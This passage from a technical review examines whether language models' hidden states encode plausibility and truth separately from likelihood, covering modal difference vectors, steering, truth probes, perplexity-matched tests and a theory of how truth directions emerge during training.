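The number of inputs probably explains little of the modal difference vectors' advantage, since regressions on three principal components or three random vectors generally did worse. Removing any one of the modal difference vectors made predictions significantly worse for the four-way categories, but not for Goulding and colleagues' scenarios, the source of the cloud example. Lepori and colleagues do not report a regression on a single vector, which would have the same number of inputs as the regression on likelihood.

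It is harder to rule out that the modal difference vectors do well because they were fitted to labelled pairs. The random vectors show that using labels to choose a good layer does not explain the result, but those vectors were not averaged over labelled pairs. Research on grammar provides some evidence against the fitting explanation. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probes beat log-probability at recognising ungrammatical sentences in standard tests but did worse than log-probability on the plausibility pairs that Kauf and colleagues had used. Fitting a direction to labels is therefore not always enough to beat likelihood at judging plausibility. Li and Kim also found that their grammar probes lost only 1.06 percentage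 points on average when the sentences became implausible, so the modal difference vectors are probably not just a general signal of well-formed text.

A fairer comparison would use an output measure trained on the same labels. It could learn how to weight each word's surprisal, frequency and relation to the topic. Such a measure might close part of the gap, especially since the probability of a key word can track plausibility better than the probability of the whole sentence. Rescaling the sentence's likelihood would not help with the microscope pairs, because any formula that always rises with likelihood puts the sentences in each pair in the same wrong order.

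The vectors almost certainly contain some information about likelihood. Wang and colleagues could predict 51 to 68% of the variance in sentences' mean log-probability from the hidden state at the last token, depending on the model. In the data used to build the vectors, sentences about probable events also have a higher average likelihood than sentences about impossible ones, so averaging the differences captures likelihood along with anything else that differs.

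A simplified example shows why the adversarial pairs matter. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for likelihood and one for possibility. If the possible sentences in the training pairs are 2 higher in likelihood and 1 higher in possibility, the vector is (2, 1). In a new, adversarial pair, the possible sentence is 1 lower in likelihood and 1 higher in possibility, a difference of (−1, 1). The projection is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so the vector scores the impossible sentence higher. A vector of (1, 2) would give +1, and the pair would be classified correctly. The real vectors usually classified such pairs correctly, so they must contain something besides likelihood that is strong enough to outweigh it.

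The directions may reflect a feature of the nouns, such as whether they name living things, rather than possibility. The principal components also separated the microscope pairs well, although they came from encyclopaedia text and plausibility labels were used only to choose among them. This suggests that a broad property of text may be enough to separate those pairs, without a specific marker of impossible events.

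Lepori and colleagues correlated projections onto the vectors with people's ratings of sentences to see what the vectors represent. The probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with ratings of how likely the event was, and less with anything else, including log-probabilities from GPT-2 XL. But the event ratings were for the sentences used to build the vector, while the log-probabilities were for 2,000 varied sentences from another source, so the two correlations aren't comparable. The improbable–impossible vector correlated with how likely the event was, how easy it was to picture, whether the sentence made sense and whether it was grammatical. The vector for the boundary between possible and impossible events, the boundary that matters most here, is therefore one of the hardest to interpret.

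### Steering with the vectors

In an appendix, Lepori and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that the modal difference vectors also affect what a model writes. They wrote 30 sentence openings, such as "Someone fed the child with a", and had Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B continue them. During this process, the researchers added a vector, multiplied by five, to the models' hidden states at every token.

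Some of the steered continuations look convincing. In Gemma's unsteered continuations, a child was fed with a spoon or a bottle of milk. Steering towards impossible events changed this to a song, a video game and a snake, and steering towards inconceivable events changed it to a smile. But when the researchers steered Llama towards inconceivable events, the continuations had someone hitting a ball with a hammer, a bat or a club, which are all possible. Under the same kind of steering, Gemma's continuations included "team" in all four published examples, whether the sentence was about furniture, a child, a car or a garden. The vector may work partly by raising the probability of a few particular words.

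The only quantitative result is that the steered continuations had higher surprisal under the unsteered model, with surprisal rising from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. This is weak evidence because surprisal measures likelihood, which the vectors are supposed to differ from, and a large enough disturbance of the hidden states tends to make any model's output less likely. Lepori and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, and they did not ask people to sort the continuations into categories. The order could also come from the lengths of the vectors, if those for more distant categories are longer. The case for modal difference vectors is therefore much weaker on use than on accuracy.

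### Overlap with logical validity

Impossibility can also be logical, as in a square circle. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 short texts built around 17 puzzles, including "This sentence is false." On puzzles absent from its training, a linear probe separated coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where chance is 0.5. Lee compared the probe with baselines based on text length and word patterns but not likelihood, and every coherent statement was written as a control. The study is too small and too confounded to show a separate signal for logical impossibility.

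Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi's (2025) larger study of logic, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, raises doubts about how cleanly models store such signals. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world, so their results concern truth more than the plausibility of events. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false.

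People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe, and all ten models did the same when they had to answer immediately. Qwen2.5-32B correctly identified 100% of the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. It correctly identified 98% of the invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 68% of those with true ones. The researchers call the average of these two gaps, about 0.35, the content effect. It would be 0 if the truth of the conclusion did not affect how the model judged validity.

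To find the two directions, Bertolazzi and colleagues asked each model to judge arguments as valid or invalid and, separately, to judge single conclusions as true or false. They took the hidden state at the last token before each answer and grouped these states by the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. They computed one direction as the difference between the mean states for arguments judged valid and invalid, and the other as the difference between the mean states for conclusions judged true and false.

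They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity was 0.48 to 0.64, or angles of about 61 to 50 degrees. Two control directions, for whether a request is harmless and for whether one term is broader than another, had similarities of −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction. These figures are averages over only the layers where steering flipped more than three quarters of the answers.

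Adding the truth vector could also make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity vector could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, this steering flipped more than 75% of judgements for at least one choice of layer. Content effects tended to be larger for models and prompts where the two vectors were more similar.

A model can evidently still get the logic mostly right when the directions overlap. When models reasoned step by step before answering, Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.35 to about 0.10, and the other models generally improved too, but across models the vectors were about as similar as before.

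One possible reason is how the researchers collected the hidden states. Just before a model answers "valid" or "true", its hidden state must carry that answer, and both answers express agreement. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction for agreement in Qwen2.5-14B. They derived it from whether the model supported or opposed statements of opinion, such as one about legal abortion. Across simple statements about the order of the alphabet, positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with those along a truth direction. Steering the model along the agreement direction also changed how it classified the sentiment of headlines. Lu and colleagues conclude that a single axis represents both "good" and "true".

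Agreement is a likely source of much of the overlap between validity and truth, but not all of it. If it were the only source, the direction for harmless requests should also have lined up with validity, since harmless is the favourable answer, and in Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment it did not. Modal difference vectors are less affected by this problem, because Lepori and colleagues recorded hidden states at the end of a plain sentence, with no question for the model to answer. But they did not measure how closely their vectors align with directions for truth, so it is unclear whether a model represents possibility separately from truth.

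## Truth directions and the tests that hold likelihood apart

The search for a truth signal in hidden states began a few years before the work on modal difference vectors and faces the same problem, that a probe tracking only likelihood can appear to detect truth. The first methods, from 2022 and 2023, did little to rule this out. Later studies tested probes on statements where likelihood was uninformative or misleading, and the best probes still worked on simple facts. Steering gives weaker evidence, because steering along a direction for likely text can change a model's verdicts about as much as steering along some truth directions.

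### Training a classifier on true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some internal record of truth to predict what comes next. Text containing "The sun orbits the Earth" will probably go on to explain that this is an old misconception, while text with the correct claim is more likely to move on to other planets. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* later examined a similar idea in an artificial setting. A model with such a record could still write falsehoods because it commits to one token at a time, and an opening such as "Pluto is the smallest" leaves few true endings.

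To test for such a record, they wrote 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they filled in sentences from a table and made false versions by taking a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b on each statement and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers, rather than a linear probe, to classify the models' hidden states as true or false. They trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

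Accuracy at each model's best layer averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. For LLaMA-2-7b, it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. When the researchers instead showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it for a verdict, its accuracy averaged only 54%.

Azaria and Mitchell rejected sentence probability as a measure of truth because length and word frequency affect it so much, though they thought it could help choose between two similar sentences. The table gives some of their examples, with probabilities from OPT-6.7b.

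| Statement | True or false | Sentence probability | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O is water, which is essential for humans | True | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.90 |
| Humans don't need water | False | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| The world is round and rotates | True | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.62 |
| The Earth is flat | False | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| Kevin Duarnt (misspelt) is a basketball player | True | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.71 |
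| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | True | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.05 |

Their full list has 17 statements. Ranking them by sentence probability gives an AUROC of 0.24, far worse than chance, while the classifier's scores give 0.97. But the list is meant as an illustration, and raw probability is a weak baseline. A fairer baseline compares the probability of the same statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that", which cancels the effects of length and word frequency. On the main dataset, this baseline averaged only 56% accuracy with OPT-6.7b, so the output probabilities still predicted truth poorly after the correction.

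The classifier may still have relied on likelihood. A random atomic number makes a statement about hydrogen false, but it also makes the statement's ending unlikely, and a classifier reading the last hidden state could detect that.

### Searching without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a method that works without statements labelled true or false. They were concerned that people can label only what they can check, while a model might learn facts that its trainers don't know. The method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

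The researchers take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They record the hidden state for each version, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. From every "Yes" state they subtract the average "Yes" state, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then turns each state into a probability *p* that the answer is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all questions:

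L = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which is 0.85 in the first case. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" doesn't change the loss, so the researchers chose whichever labelling gave the higher test accuracy.

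Across ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Another experiment, directly relevant to likelihood, began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe was evidently not just copying the model's output, but this evidence comes from a single model, because the misleading prompt had little effect on most of the others.

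The method assumes that few features besides truth satisfy the consistency condition, but likelihood can satisfy it too. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "Yes" and "No" after a question, those two probabilities add up to about one, so a probe that recovered them would satisfy the first term of the loss.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth, such as whether a question contains the letter q. Let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* has a first term of [*h* − *h*]² = 0 and a second term of min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0.

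The proof doesn't show which of these probes training will find, so they also ran experiments. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about film reviews and applied the method to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Taking the first principal component of the differences within pairs worked about as well as the consistency loss. The method therefore seems to find whichever feature is most prominent, and researchers who want to find truth specifically need either labels or very carefully chosen statements.

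### Statements in which truth and likelihood disagree

Marks and Tegmark's simplest statements follow the templates "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]", and two further sets negate these statements with "not". Other sets compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one using "larger than" and one using "smaller than", or join two city statements with "and" or "or". They also adapted three less tidy collections from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's company statements. They drew the incorrect country in each false statement in proportion to how often it appeared in true statements, so that a statement ending in "China", for example, was no more likely to be true than any other.

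They then measured the correlation between each statement's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations, so likelihood alone would detect truth very well on both. It was −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations, so judging truth by likelihood would usually give the wrong answer on those.

To decide which hidden states to probe, the researchers gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that asked whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." was true. They replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from a prompt about Toronto. Replacing the state at the statement's last word or at the full stop moved the model's answer towards "TRUE", which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. They probed the states at the full stop.

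Their main probe uses the difference in means between true and false statements, θ. After centring the data, it gives the probability that a statement with hidden state *x* is true:

*p*(*x*) = σ(θᵀ*x*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the test statements come from the same set as the training statements, the researchers use σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹*x*) instead, where Σ describes how hidden states vary within each group. Suppose true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and one topic adds 3 to both numbers while a second subtracts 3. The difference in means, θ, is then (2, 0). A true statement on the second topic has the hidden state (−2, −3), so θᵀ*x* = −4 and the simple probe classifies it as false. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the direction to roughly (1, −1), which cancels the topic's effect and gives −2 + 3 = 1, so the corrected probe classifies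 the statement as true.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, would also find a direction close to (1, −1). That direction sorts these statements better, but truth varies along (1, 0). The difference matters when researchers use a direction for steering.

### Testing probes on new kinds of statement

The researchers trained probes on one collection and tested them on others. As a further control, they built a set called "likely", with no factual statements. They had LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens, and for the last token they chose either the model's most likely option or its 100th most likely. One passage breaks off after saying that someone installed a piece of software "together".

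Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, but worse than chance on sets where the two conflict. A probe that had learned something irrelevant to factual statements would score about 50%. The lower scores show that these probes were still detecting likelihood, which gave the wrong answers on these sets. Truth probes that do well on the same statements must be using something other than likelihood.

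A probe could also use the wording of the statements as a shortcut. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how well this shortcut works by training classifiers without access to a language model, using only the words, word pairs and short runs of letters in each statement. Their accuracy is the floor a probe has to beat before its score is much evidence about the model.

Within a single set, the floor is near chance for most of the statements (0.46 for cities), but it is 0.99 and 0.97 for the number comparisons. A statement that begins with "ninety-six is larger than" is nearly always true when the numbers stop at ninety-nine, so a high probe score on these sets is not evidence that the model has compared the numbers. Garg also trained the wording classifiers on one set, tested them on another, and compared them with the published difference-in-means probes.

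| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | LLaMA-2-13B probe | LLaMA-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Garg expresses such results as the probe's gain over the floor divided by the largest possible gain, which in the first row is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. A low floor rules out wording as the explanation for a probe's success, but it doesn't rule out likelihood. A classifier that has never seen the word "silla" can't tell whether it means "neighbor", while a language model assigns the false translation a low probability.

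The second row is the best evidence in this literature for a truth signal distinct from likelihood. The probes there separate true from false statements almost perfectly, even though wording doesn't help and the false statements tend to be likelier. They succeed because they were trained on city statements, where the true ones tend to be likelier, together with negated city statements, where the false ones do. Combining the two sets largely cancels the likelihood part of the difference in means.

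In the third row, without that cancellation, the 70B probe trained only on plain city statements scored 0.37 on the negated ones, much as a detector of likelihood would. Marks and Tegmark suggest that hidden states also contain a feature for close association, such as that between Beijing and China, which tracks truth in plain statements but not in negated ones. In the last row, the 13B probe scored 0.07, close to the wording classifier, which got every statement wrong. A probe can therefore score high on one set by detecting truth, association or wording, and only the choice of training and test statements can distinguish them. Even then, the direction may not carry over to other settings. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that it depends on the layer, task and instructions, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*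 (2025) reports unrelated directions for different tasks.

### Steering with truth and with likelihood

Marks and Tegmark next steered the models with these directions. They put two labelled translation statements before the one under test and recorded D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They added the probe's vector to the hidden states at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement in the probe's training set would produce the same probe output as the average true one.

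The normalized indirect effect is the share of the gap between true and false statements that this change covers. For false statements it is:

NIE = (D(false, steered) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

Suppose D averages 0.4 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and steering raises the average for false statements to 0.25. The effect is then (0.25 + 0.6) / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.85. A value of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The formula for true statements swaps "true" and "false". The figures below are all for plain translation statements.

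| Vector fitted to | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, negated cities | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
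| Larger than | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than, smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The second row is impressive because a vector computed from statements about cities almost reverses the 13B model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, reproduced that row's 13B results to within 0.03.

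The vector from likely text is harder to explain, because it makes a poor truth probe yet had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark call it a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth vectors. It was weaker than the best truth vector, but not all of them. In the 13B model, it had larger effects in both directions than the truth vector fitted to both number sets, and in the 70B model it was better than the cities vector at making the model treat false statements as true. It was clearly weaker only at making the 70B model reject true statements. Its effect there was 0.27, while every difference-in-means truth vector reached at least 0.89.

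They suggest that the vector works because true translations are nearly always the likely ones. That correlation can only be part of the explanation, because later layers must respond to something in the vector for the model to output "TRUE". Those layers may use a well-fitting last word as evidence that a statement is true, which would be a sensible rule for plain translations. Or the difference in means may include a general marker of error as well as likelihood, since a passage that ends in its 100th most likely token often makes no sense.

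Some of the advantage of the difference in means may also come from the length of its vector, which spans the whole distance between two group averages. Under the scaling rule, a logistic regression vector covers only the part of that distance that lies along its own direction, so it can never be longer than the difference-in-means vector. The reported effects include no comparison with a random vector of equal length.

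Steering on negated translations would help settle the question. A fitting last word usually makes a negated statement false, so if the model uses likelihood as evidence, the likelihood vector should stop pushing it towards "TRUE" on these statements, while a truth vector should still push it that way. The published effects are only for plain translations, where both explanations predict the same result.

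### Whether one token is an adequate control

The true and false versions of a city or translation statement differ only in the last word or two. The "likely" set closely imitates this difference by changing only the last token, so it controls well for surprise at the end of a statement.

This control works less well for the likelihood of a whole sentence. The early part of each passage is ordinary text in both groups, so the probe isn't trained to detect a build-up of mildly unlikely words. A joint statement about two cities can contain an error in the middle, long before the full stop where the probe reads the hidden state. The passages also break off at an arbitrary point, whereas the factual statements are complete. Rank is also a crude measure of surprise, because the 100th most likely token may be only somewhat less probable than the first when many words could come next, but far less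 probable when the next word is predictable.

The negated statements fill much of this gap, since the correlations of −0.63 and −0.89 use the probability of the entire statement. Probes without such a test still have this weakness. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which uses the same training procedure, still lists coherence and likelihood among the properties its truth probes may track.

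### Matching true and false statements on perplexity

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, took a more direct approach by choosing false statements with about the same likelihood under the model as the true ones. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got nearly the same accuracies, but objected that many of the original false statements are absurd, such as one about flying zebras.

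Their replacement procedure starts from a true statement and substitutes every other value from the dataset. The model then computes the perplexity of each version. If the true statement is not among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, the researchers drop the fact because they assume the model has not learned it. Otherwise, they keep the false versions whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true one and choose one at random, weighted towards the most likely. For "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", the old false version ended in "Cs" and the new one ends in "Tm".

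The limit of 1.1 is fairly strict. If two statements have ten tokens each, the true one can be at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely as the false one. But this is only an upper limit, so false statements can be much more likely than the true ones, and they often had lower perplexity.

The table gives the accuracy of the original type of classifier on layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7b, again on topics absent from its training.

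| Topic | Old training, old test | Old training, matched test | Matched training, matched test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Elements | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The middle column is the most useful for separating truth from likelihood. A classifier trained on matched statements could in principle learn that the likelier version is often the false one. A classifier trained on the old statements, if it learned likelihood at all, would have learned the opposite rule, which should fail on the matched statements. It averaged 0.74 on them, so most of its success came from something other than likelihood. OPT-6.7b did less well, averaging 0.65 at its best layer.

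Accuracy still fell by about nine percentage points in LLaMA-2-7b. Likelihood may explain the drop, but the matched statements are also harder in other ways. For example, saying that a crocodile lives in grassland is a subtler error than saying that a zebra flies, regardless of how likely the words are. The largest drop was also measured on only 116 statements, all about animals.

Matching keeps the likelihood of true and false statements close together. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead changed the likelihood of both at once by adding typos, putting the words in an unusual order, negating the statements or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on each altered version. On Azaria and Mitchell's unaltered statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as average perplexity rose. This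 also happened across ten models and on harder datasets, even for questions that the model answered correctly. P(True) declined faster than the probes did.

Some of this decline may come from damage to the content, since a typo in a name can hide which city a statement is about. But the result suggests a connection between truth and likelihood that matched pairs cannot reveal. A probe may use a signal other than likelihood and still work best on text to which the model assigns high likelihood.

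### Sentences that the model wrote itself

Templates make it easy to control likelihood, but they don't look much like the text that models produce. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b continue from true statements and kept 245 sentences that made factual claims, which three people checked. Their classifier, trained on the template statements, reached an AUROC of up to 0.76. It labeled about 70% of the sentences true, but fewer than half were, so its accuracy was at most 64%. Adjusting the threshold on a separate part of the data raised this to 71%.

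Servedio and colleagues set a harder test with trivia questions. They sampled ten answers to each question from the model, had GPT-4o mini compare them with the correct answer, and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. LLaMA-2-7b, for example, wrote both that Arthur was married to Guinevere and that Lancelot was. Because the answers came from the model itself, false statements can rarely be identified by an odd ending. Even classifiers trained on such statements averaged only 59% accuracy for LLaMA-2-7b and 58% for OPT-6.7b at their best layers, and results on two other question sets were similar.

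This score is much lower than on the matched templates, probably partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers intended to select facts that the model has learned but sometimes gets wrong. A model that answers correctly half the time may instead be picking at random between two names it associates with the question, and then its hidden states would contain little information about which one is right. Questions that the model usually answers correctly would make a better test, because missing knowledge could not explain a probe's failure to detect the occasional errors.

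## How predicting text can produce a truth signal

Pretraining text is not labelled as true or false, so it is not obvious why a language model's hidden states should separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that this separation arises because the truth of the preceding text helps the model predict what comes next. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore give the second a higher probability.

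### Whether false statements cluster

To test the hypothesis, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. They kept 71,274 event mentions with definite labels, from 2,913 articles, and 2.09% of the mentions were labeled "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false with a probability of 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. Finding one certain-false event in an article therefore raises the chance that another event there is certain-false from about 2% to about 4%.

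However, a "certain-false" event is one that the text says did not happen, which is different from a false statement. For *MAVEN-FACT*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge each event from the text alone, without outside knowledge. "The garrison did not surrender" contains a certain-false event, the surrender, but the sentence may be true. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) took them from English Wikipedia for *MAVEN*. Some are about concert tours, and an article about a cancelled tour will mention several concerts that never took place. The figures therefore show that events reported as not happening cluster in articles, perhaps because of the topic. It is still plausible that unreliable sources make several false claims at once, but testing this would take a corpus of statements checked against outside evidence.

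### The value of one hidden bit

The researchers next built artificial data in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. A true example might be "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject has exactly one correct attribute. A hidden bit, T, determines whether an example contains two correct attributes or two random ones. The wording gives no clue to T, so a model can infer it only by comparing the first attribute with what it has learned about the first subject.

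Suppose that 80% of examples are true and there are 512 possible attributes. A model that does not use T does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.8 and spreading the rest evenly. Its surprisal in bits (base-2 logarithms) is about 0.32 on true examples and 11.32 on false ones. A model that uses T can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 on true examples, for a surprisal of 0. On false examples, it spreads probability evenly over all 512 attributes, for a surprisal of 9. Using T saves 0.32 bits on 80% of examples and 2.32 bits on the other 20%, an average of 0.72 bits.

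When the list of attributes is long, the average saving is the binary entropy of ρ, the share of true examples:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

| Share of true examples | Bits saved per example |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |

The benefit is small when falsehoods are rare, because a model that always predicts the truth is then usually right. It is probably even smaller in real text. The two halves of an artificial example are always both true or both random, but the Wikipedia figures imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between the labels of two events in the same article. However, a real document contains many statements, which give a model more evidence about the document's reliability and more chances to use that evidence.

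### Comparing the text with memory

The simplest model Ravfogel and colleagues analysed has one attention layer, which averages over the tokens so far, and no feed-forward network. Each token has its own coordinates, so the researchers could read the mechanism from the trained weights. When the layer processes a subject, it adds the attribute it has stored for that subject and subtracts the subject. When it processes an attribute, it adds the subject that attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute.

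For "France" followed by "Paris", these contributions are:

(−France + Paris) + (France − Paris) = 0

For "France" followed by "Rome", nothing cancels:

(−France + Paris) + (Italy − Rome) = −France + Paris + Italy − Rome

In the trained model, the terms have different strengths. If the subject terms have strengths α₁ and α₂ and the attribute terms have strengths β₁ and β₂, a match reduces the squared length of this sum by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, so a true pair always leaves a shorter vector than a false one.

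A linear probe cannot detect this difference in length directly. For example, the hidden states of the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same vector as those of the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. The probe scores each pair with a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the two true pairs have the same total score as the two false ones. The scores therefore can't be above a threshold for both true pairs and below it for both false ones.

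Normalization, a standard step in transformers that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, removes this obstacle. Suppose all four strengths are 1. At the first attribute, the hidden state also contains one unit for the token itself and one for its position, and averaging over two tokens halves the four terms above. The hidden state's squared length is then 1 + 1 = 2 for a true pair and 1 + 1 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for a false one. After rescaling to length 1, the coordinate for position is 1/√2, or 0.71, for true pairs and 1/√3, or 0.58, for false ones, so a probe can separate them with that coordinate alone.

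Normalization also changes the model's next prediction. After "France" and "Rome", the terms that did not cancel take up part of the vector's fixed length, so the score for "British" shrinks. "Paris" is also still in the vector, and the researchers prove that it ties with "British" for the highest score. After "France" and "Paris", the correct answer alone has the highest score. The model is therefore more confident after a true statement, as it should be given the hidden bit.

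The researchers also prove that training can find this structure very quickly. In a version without position coordinates, two large updates to improve prediction of the first attribute and one to improve prediction of the second are enough, apart from small errors. This works even if every training example is true, so the truth signal in the simplest model does not depend on false statements clustering together. Once the model can learn where to direct its attention, however, the signal does seem to require false examples. With only true examples, such a model learns to attend only to the current subject and loses the information about the earlier pair. False examples make that pair useful for prediction, so the model continues to attend to it.

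### Memorising first, separating later

In a more realistic version, the researchers trained all the parameters, including the attention weights and the vectors for each token. The data covered 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the examples were true. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. At that stage, it gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 even on false examples, where some other attribute almost always follows. Its hidden states abruptly began to separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident on false examples.

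The order makes sense because a model cannot detect a mismatch before it has stored something to compare the text with. The separation took longer to appear as the share of true examples rose, and it appeared at 99.9% but not at 100%. This is consistent with the hidden bit becoming less useful for prediction as that share rises, although the model also has fewer false examples to learn from.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers, with feed-forward networks, on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. They joined sentences in pairs that were both true or both false. The models again memorised first, and by the end of training the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. Each model was trained on only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't test whether one direction can separate true from false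 across many kinds, as in Marks and Tegmark's transfer from cities to Spanish vocabulary. The one-layer mechanism might make this possible, because a mismatch shrinks the same position coordinate whatever the fact.

### Signs of the same process in larger models

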